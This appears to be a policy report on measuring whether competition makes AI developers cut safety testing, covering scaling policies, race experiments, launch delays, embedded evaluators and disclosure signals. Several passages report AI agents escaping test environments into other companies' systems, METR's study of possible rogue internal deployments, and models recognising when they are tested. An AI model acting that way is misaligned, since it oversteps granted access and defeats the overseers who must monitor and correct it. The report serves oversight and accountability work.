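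One reasonable argument for such a clause is that a company protects few people by holding back a dangerous system if anybody can already use a similar one from a careless company. But if every developer adopted the clause, the standard for all of them could fall to just above that of the least careful. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the process.

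The clause shows that OpenAI is willing to let competition lower its requirements, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so. The promise of a public acknowledgement makes use of the clause easier to check. If OpenAI weakens a safeguard because of a rival, it must either say so publicly or break its own policy. The framework was still in force in 2026, when OpenAI described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's posts about Astra, the first model it placed at the framework's "Critical" level, describe added safeguards and do not invoke the clause.

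Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reported that the new version replaces this pledge with more flexible responses.

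Anthropic gave competition as part of the reason for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes the policy's argument that, if careful developers stopped, they would lose the ability to do safety research and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The revised policy also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, in force since July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

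This is the clearest public case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and naming its rivals as a cause. It isn't evidence that Anthropic tested any model less. A promise to pause matters only when the condition for pausing is met, and the new policy adds other duties, including regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and outside review. Anthropic (2026) also gave a broader reason for the change, saying that more than two years of experience had shown it the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. Observers can check the next few releases against both versions of the policy. If a release went ahead under the new policy when the old one would have required a pause, that would be a race-driven shortfall against past practice, since Anthropic has already named competition as a cause of the change.

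Company leaders have since said publicly that they are moving too fast. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, even if the details still needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the leaders' position as "none of us can slow down alone". A company that paused while the others continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Amodei added that even a slowdown among democracies has limits, because of a perceived need to stay ahead of China.

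These statements are admissions about motive from the people who decide on launches, but they also serve the speakers' interests. If no company can slow down alone, none is to blame for failing to, and a leader who wants a law that binds his rivals has a reason to say he can't slow down without one. The statements also concern the pace of progress in general, not the testing of any particular model. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between slowing rivals, which a company can't do, and slowing itself, which it can. OpenAI had paused some of its own training only a month earlier.

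### Races in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun a real launch without the rival, but an experiment could compare people who face a competitor with people who don't. The largest recent attempt is a July 2026 study by Fernández Domingos and Han, who recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each played a company racing one other participant to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the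 player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices, and it didn't.

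They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it next. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers warn against reading any of these figures as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

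The main limitation for an observer of AI companies is that every player had a rival, so the study can't show how much of the Unsafe play resulted from competition. Unsafe development paid better in every round, so people might have chosen it just as often if they had played alone. A fourth group playing for the same prize without rivals would have helped answer the question. The players were also members of the public who risked only their own winnings, while a developer's mistakes can harm people outside the company.

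In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and humans did so 56% of the time. Human players varied widely from one another, whereas most of the models each kept to a narrow range.

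In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which resembles the human pattern. After being told that its company's executive had a high tolerance for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. When the researchers tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report the same check for the seven models they compared with humans. These results suggest that if simulated races were used to estimate what a company would have done without a rival, the estimate would depend mainly on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions.

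### Launches that slowed down

If competition always won, no developer would delay a model that was nearly ready. Between April and September 2026, developers and the US government delayed or restricted several models, for different reasons:

| Model | Who held it back | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Access for selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5, June | US government | Offline for two to three weeks, after its release |
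| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the US government's request | 13 days of limited access before the public launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI | Pauses in training, and a delayed release |

OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model is the best evidence against the view that competition alone determines launch timing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown.

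On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. According to OpenAI, the large run restarted on 28 August, and Astra came out the following week.

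OpenAI therefore gave up time on its most important model while its rivals kept working. But the pause came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, so regulators and customers were also watching. Some of the work protected OpenAI's own systems, which it had commercial reasons to protect anyway. The company never published a planned launch date, so nobody outside can say how many days Astra lost. Even so, a company worried only about its rivals would probably have tried to avoid this delay. Two years earlier, however, OpenAI had fitted GPT-4o's tests into a single week to keep a launch date, so one delay doesn't show how it will treat the next model.

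GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own priorities, because the request to limit its release came from outside the company. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials cleared a wide release after more tests by CAISI. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

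The preview gave CAISI at most eight more business days to test before the public launch. The extra time was good for safety work, but the government deserves the credit, and the launch date doesn't show how OpenAI would have behaved on its own. An observer counting launches near rivals' launches should mark GPT-5.6 as "date set partly by government" and calculate the result with and without it.

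Fable 5 was already public when the US government restricted it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the freeze lasted roughly three weeks and ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts two weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that, with GPT-5.6, this was the second time in a month that the general public had lost access to a leading developer's best model or had to wait for it. The developers did not choose these restrictions, so neither case counts as restraint by the developer.

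The freeze does suggest another way to test whether competition is the cause. For a few weeks, the government removed Anthropic's best public model from the market for reasons unrelated to how carefully other companies tested theirs. If competition shortens testing, developers preparing launches at that time should have tested for longer than usual, because they had a little less reason to hurry. But three weeks was probably too short to change anyone's plans, particularly since rivals could expect Fable 5 to return and the government was also holding back OpenAI's new model. A freeze of several months would be more informative, if someone had recorded the other developers' usual testing windows before it began.

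## Safety work before release and access from inside

The testing window, the lag before a system card and the number of days between rival launches all depend on a release date. Developers use their models internally before that date, sometimes for months, and none of these measures shows whether they did enough safety work during that time.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders know about the pause only because Amodei chose to announce it, and while it lasts, those who rely on release dates will learn very little about how carefully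 Anthropic handles the models it keeps in-house.

### Use inside the company

Before a powerful model is released, employees can misuse it, thieves can steal it, and it can act against its developer's wishes. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument early. METR agreed that testing before release prevents many harms, but it wanted developers to test earlier, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and disclose more throughout development.

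Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April 2026, so staff probably had it by late February. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart that dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. From late February to late September, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. The observer's record could use METR's rule and include a column for the day most employees got access, though few companies publish that date.

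Competition gives a developer a direct reason to start internal use early. A stronger model can speed up the company's own research, so a week of testing before staff can use it may delay the next model, even if the public launch is months away.

Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Even 20 business days with the old tests might have missed these failures, and OpenAI caught them because it had limited and monitored the model's use.

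### Two months at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got out of their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some unauthorised activity in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite a brief by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

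OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same period. The launch looks fairly careful in the record, with an outside evaluation by METR and 13 days of limited access before the public release. An observer could not have learned from the row that OpenAI had seen an unexplained warning sign. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

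The two-month delay doesn't prove that OpenAI cut corners. Engineers at a large company see plenty of odd activity, most of it presumably harmless, so to judge the delay an outsider would need to know how many similar signs turned out to mean nothing. OpenAI had also made no public promise about how fast it would investigate. There is stronger evidence in the October letter, where members of Congress claimed that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests and were told that testing had to move fast. If that is accurate, haste may explain part of the delay.

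After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, as Rosenbacke and colleagues also recount. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how thoroughly a company searches, and a developer that never searches its transcripts will report none.

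Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it. This would be a useful sixth signal if companies published it, but a company with poor monitoring notices the first sign late, so its interval looks short. An observer would therefore also need the date the trouble started, which investigators can sometimes establish from logs afterwards.

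### What METR saw at four companies

An outsider can study how a company uses its models internally without waiting for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

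METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

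OpenAI's engineers first saw warning signs about two months after the assessment ended. The incident doesn't quite match METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but METR was right to take the possibility seriously while the agents were still working only inside companies.

METR acknowledges that any company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and that METR would not have told the public. The four companies named are therefore the ones that stayed to the end. Outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out, or whether METR ever asked xAI to take part.

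Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only when it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Observers can use the report to judge the state of the industry, but not to show that one developer monitors its models less carefully than another.

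The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they decided which of their secrets METR could include. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, but it did not become standard practice. In June, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A second round with the same questions would be more useful than the first, since it could show whether monitoring had improved as fast as the models.

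### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's principles for such work, which included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but it means assessors will publish problems some time after finding them, so they should state when they first told the company.

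OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. The table draws on descriptions of their terms from OpenAI, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
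|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls during training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential details to come out, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model while it trains | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
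| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later the monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, test runs and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

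Evaluators get much more from access inside a developer than from a week with a finished model. With its access to monitoring records, METR could see, for example, when an alarm went off and when somebody looked into it.

The access still falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Few employees may make contact six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

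OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

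Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models the public knows least about. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In public, it can report which access requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Those passages are the best place for an observer to start, because a list of refusals is easier to compare between companies than a general verdict on safety.

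Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who work inside banks but don't depend on them for pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can freeze a product. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can bring disputes to the board's committee, so it has something like the supervisors' financial independence and ability to escalate. Its published terms don't give it power to stop a training run or a release.

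### Auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI says its four pilots are part of how it is meeting the accord that six companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The companies have agreed to hire auditors under the accord by 31 December, which could extend outside checks to developers that have announced no embedded evaluators.

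Apollo Research argues that this kind of audit can make a developer's safety claims more credible without giving away its methods, because an independent reviewer can read sensitive details of a training run and report only its conclusion. Apollo adds that this works only if several developers take part, since the reviewer has to spread the cost of its expertise. The accord has enough developers for that. But none of the five dated commitments that Stan lists is to publish the auditors' findings, and if those went only to the company's board, the public would be about as well informed as before.

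Audits would help measure corner-cutting only if the auditors answered the same questions at every company, covered internal models, and published at least the dates of their work and the limits on their access.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to review the model. Before starting, the team sets out what the review must cover, including what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

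The comparison is meant to reveal review debt, which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the serious problems and uncertainties left over from the last one. Suppose a developer finishes a generation every three months, and a single team needs four months to review each:

| Generation | Ready in month | Review starts | Review ends | Months from ready to reviewed |
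|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 7 |

The team works at the same speed throughout, but the wait for a completed review grows by a month with each generation. When the fourth generation is ready, the team has finished reviewing only the first two. Hiring a second team would remove this backlog if the two teams could work independently.

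How long a review takes compared with training is not by itself a measure of safety. If reviewers finish in two months but leave three serious findings open each time, the backlog of unresolved findings grows even though review is faster than training. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each company to publish in advance what must be complete before its next major step, which might include certain tests and a study of every serious incident.

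If a rule of this kind were enforced, the developer in the example could not start training a generation until reviewers had finished reviewing the last, so it would produce one every seven months instead of every three. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this would put the first company to adopt the rule at a disadvantage. For now, they ask companies only to publish the numbers and the rule. They would make the rule binding later through a contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed.

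They also expect companies to manipulate the numbers. A developer could start the building clock late or stop it early. It could define the review so narrowly that it excludes the difficult questions, or declare the review finished before the reviewers understand the model. They propose an independent supervisor who would keep both clocks, hold the original logs, record each stage of training separately and publish any change in the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, a company would have to keep its own time and disclose that it does.

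Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that neither number establishes safety, and that a review finished on time can be wrong. A supervisor would still depend on the developer for access and expertise. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting this kind of process.

The claim that publishing the clocks gives away nothing about a company's capabilities seems optimistic. A rival that knows a developer takes three months to build a model generation, and when it finished the last one, can guess when the next is due. Publishing the times a few months late would reduce this risk.

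### A minimum wait before internal use

A second proposal would require a developer to wait before its own staff can use a new model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post, annawang (2026) suggests that nobody should use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of calendar days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the auditor can later confirm which checkpoint the developer filed without holding a copy.

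Lawmakers would set the wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. Ten calendar days contain only six to eight business days, well below the 20 in the EU Code. A wait of 28 calendar days would match the Code.

The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This comparison makes it harder to avoid the rule by improving a model in small steps, since the steps add up. A minimum capability threshold would exempt the many models that pose little danger. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

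The developer could continue training a checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought a block would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It could also let improvements in training methods pile up unused, leading to a sudden jump when training resumed.

A developer could still call ordinary research "safety testing", or claim that a model isn't covered and hope that nobody checks. annawang proposes a penalty for a wrong claim but leaves its size open. A developer could also file the hash and do almost no testing during the wait. The filing date shows only how long the developer had to test, so the observer would also need to know what tests it ran.

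Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports a related rule under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to the text quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models during those 14 days.

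This promise is narrower than annawang's rule because it restricts only one use of the model. Staff could use it for other work from the first day. The quoted text mentions no auditor and doesn't define when a model "advances the frontier" or when training ends. Without filing dates, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps the promise.

Häggström calls a 14-day wait wholly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car near a cliff from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Gould and Bostock (2026) quantify a similar objection in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might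 gain a year or two.

These results are stronger evidence against using the wait to slow AI progress than against using it to measure safety work. Even a 10-day rule could produce a dated list of checkpoints, kept by an auditor, that shows when each model became available inside a company and how long the company had to test it first.

Brinton suggests a simpler rule, that companies should use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could then take a model's public launch as the earliest date of its use in research, though a company could still break the rule in private. Under this rule, Anthropic's pause on general releases would also have kept its newest models out of its research. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless companies also delay development and internal use.

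### Questions to put to a developer

Until developers publish such data, an observer has to ask for it. Some of the questions below are adapted from a survey in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) and from the questions that Rosenbacke and colleagues asked AI companies.

1. On what date could most employees first use this model, and which safety tests had you finished by then?
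2. When did an outside evaluator first get access to any version of it?
3. Do you require the same safety work before broad internal use as before a public release?
4. Do you log all internal use and keep the logs for at least 30 days? Who can use versions without safeguards, and when does their access expire?
5. In your last serious internal incident, when did the first warning sign appear, and when did someone understand what it meant?
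6. How long did your latest generation take to build and to check, and which findings about the previous one were still open when you began training it?
7. Who can stop a training run or withdraw a model from internal use, when did that person last do so, and would the decision stand if your competitors carried on?
8. What access did outside assessors request and not receive?

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number and a stop that the company has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can meet the last requirement by saying so. The researchers prefer this admission to a description of a process.

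The observer should send every developer the same questions on the same day and record each reply with its date. A company may have good security reasons to withhold details of an incident or of its monitoring, so a refusal to answer the fifth question is weak evidence of a shortfall. Security is a less plausible reason for refusing to say how many days passed before outsiders got access.

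## Combining the signals into a judgement

Few developers will answer all eight questions, so an observer usually has to judge a release from the five public signals. Some signals are easier to find or fake than others. They also differ in whether they are evidence that safety work fell short or that competition was the reason.

| Signal | What it measures | Availability | Base rate | Main confounder | Ease of gaming | Claim it supports |
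|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of testing | Evaluators' chance of finding dangerous abilities | Patchy | All 16 known windows are under 20 business days | Earlier access, or a small update | Moderate: early access to an unfinished checkpoint | Shortfall |
| System cards | When and how fully the public could read about risks | Good | Several late or missing in 2025, few in 2026 | Full testing, late paperwork | Easy: a thin card on time | Shortfall, mainly in publication |
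| Departures | What insiders think | Good for names, poor for team sizes | Five or more of 30 leave in 18% of years at 10% turnover | Better offers elsewhere | Moderate: transfers and confidentiality terms | Shortfall, and cause if the person gives a specific reason |
| Safety spending | How a company ranks safety | Almost none | Unknown | Differing definitions of safety | Very easy: relabel other work | Shortfall against a promised share |
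| Launch timing | Closeness to rivals' launches | Very good | About 37% fall within three days of a rival's by chance | Shared seasons and conferences | Easy: move the date by a day or two | Cause |

The 20-day figure is a poor way to tell developers apart because every known window fails it. A developer's own median is more informative. The spending signal may have no data for some time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 facts about their models. Nine of the facts concern computing power, including how a company divides it among its teams, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none of the nine.

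### How far a signal should move an estimate

An observer can confirm a missed publication deadline from the dates, but has to estimate what outsiders can't see, such as whether a developer did less safety testing, including internal tests, on a model than on its earlier comparable ones.

A signal's likelihood ratio is how much more often the signal appears when a developer cuts corners than when it doesn't. The observer starts with the odds of corner-cutting before seeing any signal and multiplies them by each signal's ratio, so ratios above 1 raise the odds and ratios below 1 lower them.

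Here is an example with invented figures, except for the 37%, which is the chance rate for launches near a rival's:

| Signal | Appears when corners are cut | Appears when they are not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing window shorter than the developer's median | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| System card out by launch day | 72% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Launch within three days of a rival's | 50% | 37% | 1.35 |

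Suppose the observer thinks that developers cut corners on 30% of releases. The starting odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. With all three signals present, the odds become

0.43 × 2 × 0.8 × 1.35 ≈ 0.93

and the probability is 0.93 / 1.93, or about 48%. The prompt card cancels part of the effect of the short window, and the nearby launch adds a little. After three signals, the observer still can't say whether corner-cutting is more likely than not.

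The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. An observer who began at 10% would end at 19%, and one who began at 50% would end at 68%. Nobody knows the right starting figure, so the result should be a range.

Real likelihood ratios would have to come from releases where someone with inside access has established what happened, and there are very few of these. GPT-4o comes closest, because a member of the team that tested it described the schedule as squeezed. Even ten confirmed cases would not be enough. If six had short windows, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. For now, the ratios are mainly useful for making an observer's assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the 2 or the 1.35 instead of the whole conclusion.

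### When two signals share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent both among releases where the developer cut corners and among careful releases. Within each group, a short window must be no more common near a rival's launch than at other times.

A crowded release calendar breaks this assumption. When four companies launch in the same month, their release dates fall close together even if they aren't racing, and each model may get fewer days of testing because evaluators have several to test at once. Multiplying both ratios therefore counts the effect of the busy month twice.

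To see the size of the error, take 100 releases where developers cut corners and 100 where they didn't, using the same invented rates:

| Releases with | Corners cut | Corners not cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short window and a nearby launch, if independent | 30 | 11 | 2.7 |
| A short window and a nearby launch, if busy months cause both | 42 | 20 | 2.1 |

In the second case, the two signals together multiply the odds by 2.1, barely more than the 2 for a short window alone. This lowers the estimate from 48% to 42%. Leaving out the nearby launch gives 41%.

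The simplest remedy is to group the signals that could share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

One clear shortfall is that Google took about five months to say whether governments had helped assess the model, although it had promised at Seoul to disclose this. The 22-day wait for the system card did not break any deadline.

Of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues scored, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Google, which they scored on Gemini 2.5, was not among them. This finding adds no weight because it reflects the same late publication, reported in another source.

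Nobody has shown that Google did less testing than usual. On the invented figures, a late model card appears in 28% of releases with cut corners and 10% of the others, a ratio of 2.8. OpenAI and Anthropic launched no flagship within three days. The absence of a nearby launch occurs in 50% of releases with cut corners and 63% of the others, a ratio of 0.79. Starting from a 30% probability that Google cut corners, the two ratios together give an estimate of 49%. However, late cards were common in early 2025. If they were only twice as common in releases with cut corners, the estimate would be 40%.

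It would be a mistake to raise the 49% to 66% by counting the UK AISI's zero days of access before release as a short window. The record has no figure for AISI's time with earlier Gemini models, so there is no median to compare with. The late card and the late access could also both follow from a single decision by Google to treat an "experimental" release as less than a launch.

There is little evidence on cause, since Google's public statements show only that it was in a hurry. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. That clause would be useful evidence if it had applied when Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, but version 3.0 came out months later, and version 2.0 had no such clause.

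The most important unknown is when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis started testing the model. If all three started after 25 March, Google broke its 2023 promise to the White House to have outsiders test its models before release. Google could settle this by publishing the date each one started.

### Claude Opus 4.6

AISI had three business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and CAISI had five, both far short of the EU Code's 20. AISI also had only half as long as it did with Opus 4.5.

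The record on publication is better. Anthropic logged its first corrections to the system card on 6 February 2026, so the card was online within a day of launch. Its separate report on the model's sabotage risk came out on 10 February, five days after launch. The same day, Anthropic changed the card's description of a commitment it had made with Opus 4.5, from covering "all future models" above that model's abilities to "all future frontier models". It said this matched the original wording. Anyone who had copied the commitment from the first version of the newer card would have held Anthropic to a stricter standard than it had agreed to.

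Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). This counts as one hit within the three-day window, like any other. Switching to a same-day window now would mean choosing the test after seeing the dates.

These are the same three signals as in the invented example, so starting from 30%, multiplying gives 48%, and allowing for a busy calendar lowers that to 42%. Starting from 10% or 50% would change the 42% to 16% or 63%. Anthropic's statements are mixed evidence, since it mentioned time pressure but also called the evaluation its most comprehensive so far.

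The same-day launch is consistent with a race being the cause, but it doesn't show whether either company moved its launch date, or which one. Anthropic didn't connect the time pressure with OpenAI. We also don't know when Anthropic set the launch date, whether AISI asked for more time, or how many hours Anthropic's own staff spent on tests compared with Opus 4.5.

A shortfall in safety testing doesn't necessarily mean that a release is dangerous. The review *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* says that outside testers get only days, which is too little time, but that proper testing would probably have supported releasing the model anyway. That may be right, but Anthropic's testing would still have fallen short of the expert standard.

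### Gaming and published ratings

Once companies know what an observer counts, they can improve the count without improving the work, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls Goodhart's law. For example, a developer could give evaluators 20 days with an early checkpoint and one day with the final version, or launch four days from a rival instead of three.

A developer could also choose which models outsiders see. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away very sick patients. Similarly, a developer could give evaluators plenty of time with minor updates and none with the riskiest models, and its average testing window would still look excellent. An observer should therefore report the shortest window and the untested models along with the average.

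Ratings published by outsiders show how companies respond to scores. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff used public documents and a 35-question survey to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

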